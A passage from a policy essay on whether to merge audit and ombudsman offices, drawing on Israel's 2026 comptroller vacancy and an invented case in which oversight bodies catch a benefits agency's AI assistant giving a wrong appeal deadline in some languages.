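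This was a good result, but a separate ombudsman could have achieved it too, since it took letters and meetings rather than an audit. Merging the offices mainly removes the delay and legal difficulty of sharing data, and it does not make agencies comply. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The State Comptroller and the Appointment Procedure* cites research on Israeli water policy in which agencies corrected only a minority of several hundred deficiencies as a direct result of audits.

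Merging also has drawbacks. If the auditors later examined the Labor Ministry's new procedures, they would be judging changes their own colleagues had asked for. Separate offices can check each other. Under the agreement between the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman and Audit Scotland (2016), Audit Scotland audits the Ombudsman, and the Ombudsman can investigate complaints about Audit Scotland.

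When one person heads both kinds of work, that person's opinions also affect both. *Is a New Wind Blowing through the State Comptroller's Office?* (Even, 2019) describes how Matanyahu Englman, then newly appointed, saw audit as a tool that supports the government and wanted to avoid audits that might affect decisions in progress. The law on real-time audits was the same as under his predecessor.

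The greatest danger became clear in 2026, when Englman's term was ending. On 3 June the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted on a successor. The retired judge Yosef Elron got 60 votes in the first round, one short of a majority, then lost the second 61 to 57 to Michael Rabello, the coalition's nominee. The ballot was supposed to be secret, but several coalition members filmed or displayed their votes. Israel National News' *In Depth* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court annulled the second round on 2 July and ordered the Knesset to repeat it. The Speaker never set a date. Englman left a few days after the ruling, and Israel had no comptroller until a newly elected Knesset chose Elron on 2 December.

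The staff kept working while the post of Israel's state comptroller was vacant, but the law gives several powers to the comptroller personally. Nobody could open new audits, publish reports or protect whistleblowers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset must elect new comptroller to fill vacant position, says legal adviser*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's vacant state comptroller role halts whistleblower protections* reported that one public employee, who said he had lost his job for reporting wrongdoing, went to the labour court instead and spent nearly 90,000 shekels (about $30,000). In October, Walla's *לראשונה בהיסטוריה* (2026) reported that the comptroller's annual report would not be submitted, for the first time in history.

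The rules on succession were partly to blame. The Knesset's legal adviser concluded that the Knesset could appoint an acting comptroller only to stand in for a serving one, whereas GAO gets an acting head automatically. But merging the roles of comptroller and ombudsman made the vacancy worse, because the employee could still have asked a separate ombudsman with a different term for protection.

Sharing data between separate offices therefore seems better than merging them, at least where the law allows it. A small country that cannot afford two sets of specialists might reasonably merge the offices. It should then give the complaints side of the merged office its own deputy, with power to act when the top post is empty.

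### A wrong deadline in one language

An invented example shows how separate offices could work together. A benefits agency has an AI assistant that answers questions in ten languages. People whose benefits stop have 30 days to appeal. The assistant gives this deadline correctly in English, but in Vietnamese it tells people they have 30 *working* days, or about 42 calendar days.

A woman relies on this answer and appeals on day 38. The agency rejects her appeal as late, and her rent is due. She calls the embedded advocate, who persuades the agency to accept the appeal and resume her payments while it is pending. The caseworker asks where she got the date, then asks the assistant the same question in both languages and sees that the answers differ.

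The advocate then asks the assistant's managers to replace the Vietnamese answer with a fixed text that a fluent speaker has checked, and to keep all conversation logs. Keeping the logs is urgent because without them nobody could find the other people who got the wrong answer. The advocate also sends a one-page notice of the fault to the ombudsman and the auditors.

The ombudsman searches past complaints and finds five from Vietnamese speakers whose appeals the agency had rejected. Staff had closed all five because the appeals really were late. Under rules like those in New South Wales, the ombudsman might need each person's consent to send these files to the auditors, since a preferred language can reveal ethnic origin. But the auditors do not need the files. They can use their own right of access to get the agency's appeal records:

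| | Vietnamese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 400 | 20,000 |
| Rejected as late | 48 (12%) | 800 (4%) |
| Of these, received on days 31 to 42 | 40 | 300 |

If Vietnamese speakers had been late as often as English speakers, the agency would have rejected about 16 of their appeals. The wrong answer may therefore explain about 32 rejections, but the figures do not show which ones. The ombudsman recommends that the agency accept all 40 appeals from days 31 to 42, because asking each person to prove what the assistant told them would be slow and unfair. The agency also has to search the logs for people who got the wrong answer and never appealed, and write to them.

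Meanwhile the auditors test 20 deadline questions in each of the ten languages. They find the same error in Khmer, although no Khmer speaker has complained. The agency traces both errors to a list of translated terms, corrects it, and repeats the whole test. It agrees to run the test again whenever it changes the assistant. The advocate helps people whose cases the agency has reopened, and the auditors ask other departments that use the same product to run the test too.

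The plan could still fail, for example if the managers had already deleted the logs, or if the agency rejected the ombudsman's recommendation and reopened only the woman's case. The offices could then publish their findings and take them to the legislature, but they could not force the agency to reopen the other cases.

### Whether overlap is worth the trouble

An agency might reasonably object to answering three offices about one assistant, because the same few engineers may have to explain the system to each office instead of fixing it. There is little evidence on how large this burden is. At the IRS, the three overseers mostly examined different things, so gaps in oversight seem to have been a bigger problem there than duplication. OECD/IDI also find that oversight bodies are fragmented and recommend that they collaborate better.

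Sharing work plans avoids some duplication. An agency could also keep one file for each high-impact system, with its test results, version history and known faults, and give that file to every overseer entitled to see it. Answering a second or third overseer's request would then take little work. Each overseer would still have to check some things itself, because a mistake in a shared file would mislead all of them.

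A more serious objection is that each office may do less because it assumes another is watching. Suppose one overseer working alone would miss 40% of faulty systems. If two worked just as hard and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if each relaxed and missed 65%, together they would miss about 42% (0.65 × 0.65), slightly more than one working alone.

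Something like this happened in Australia's benefit cancellations, where two agencies each assumed that the automation matched the law. The Scottish offices are evidently worried about a similar problem, because their agreement calls for particular care that no one's concern goes unconsidered due to confusion about which office should take it.

The best reply is for the overseers to publish a list of the government's high-impact AI systems, showing which office is responsible for checking each one and when somebody last tested it. Anyone could then see which systems had no responsible office or no recorded test. Australia's integrity agencies group, which de Vrieze describes as including the national audit office and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, might draw up such a list. The list would work only if an office had to test a system itself before entering a date, rather than rely on the agency's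 assurance.

### When one majority controls every office

The hardest objection to answer is that a hostile majority could weaken all the offices at once. One party's control of the US government in 2025 put inspectors general, TAS and GAO under pressure at the same time. Having three offices adds little protection if the same people can cut the funding of each or take control of it.

Separate terms and funding make it harder for one majority to control every overseer. If the ombudsman and the chief auditor leave office in different years, one election is less likely to decide both appointments. The European Court of Auditors staggers its members' terms, as OECD/IDI note. Britain's auditors and Parliamentary Ombudsman are funded through different routes, so a cut to one need not affect the other. But a majority that lasts for a decade can eventually fill every post and rewrite every law.

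Israel's experience suggests a more specific safeguard, a law that automatically gives a deputy full powers when a comptroller's term ends. Removing a comptroller for misconduct takes the votes of three-quarters of the Knesset, or 90 of its 120 members, but the Speaker was able to leave the post empty by not calling a vote. The Supreme Court's order did not fill it, and the appointment had to wait for an election that changed the majority. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset elects retired justice Yosef Elron as next state comptroller* reported that Elron then won by 106 votes to 6. A deputy with full powers would have kept the office working through those five months, whatever the Speaker did.
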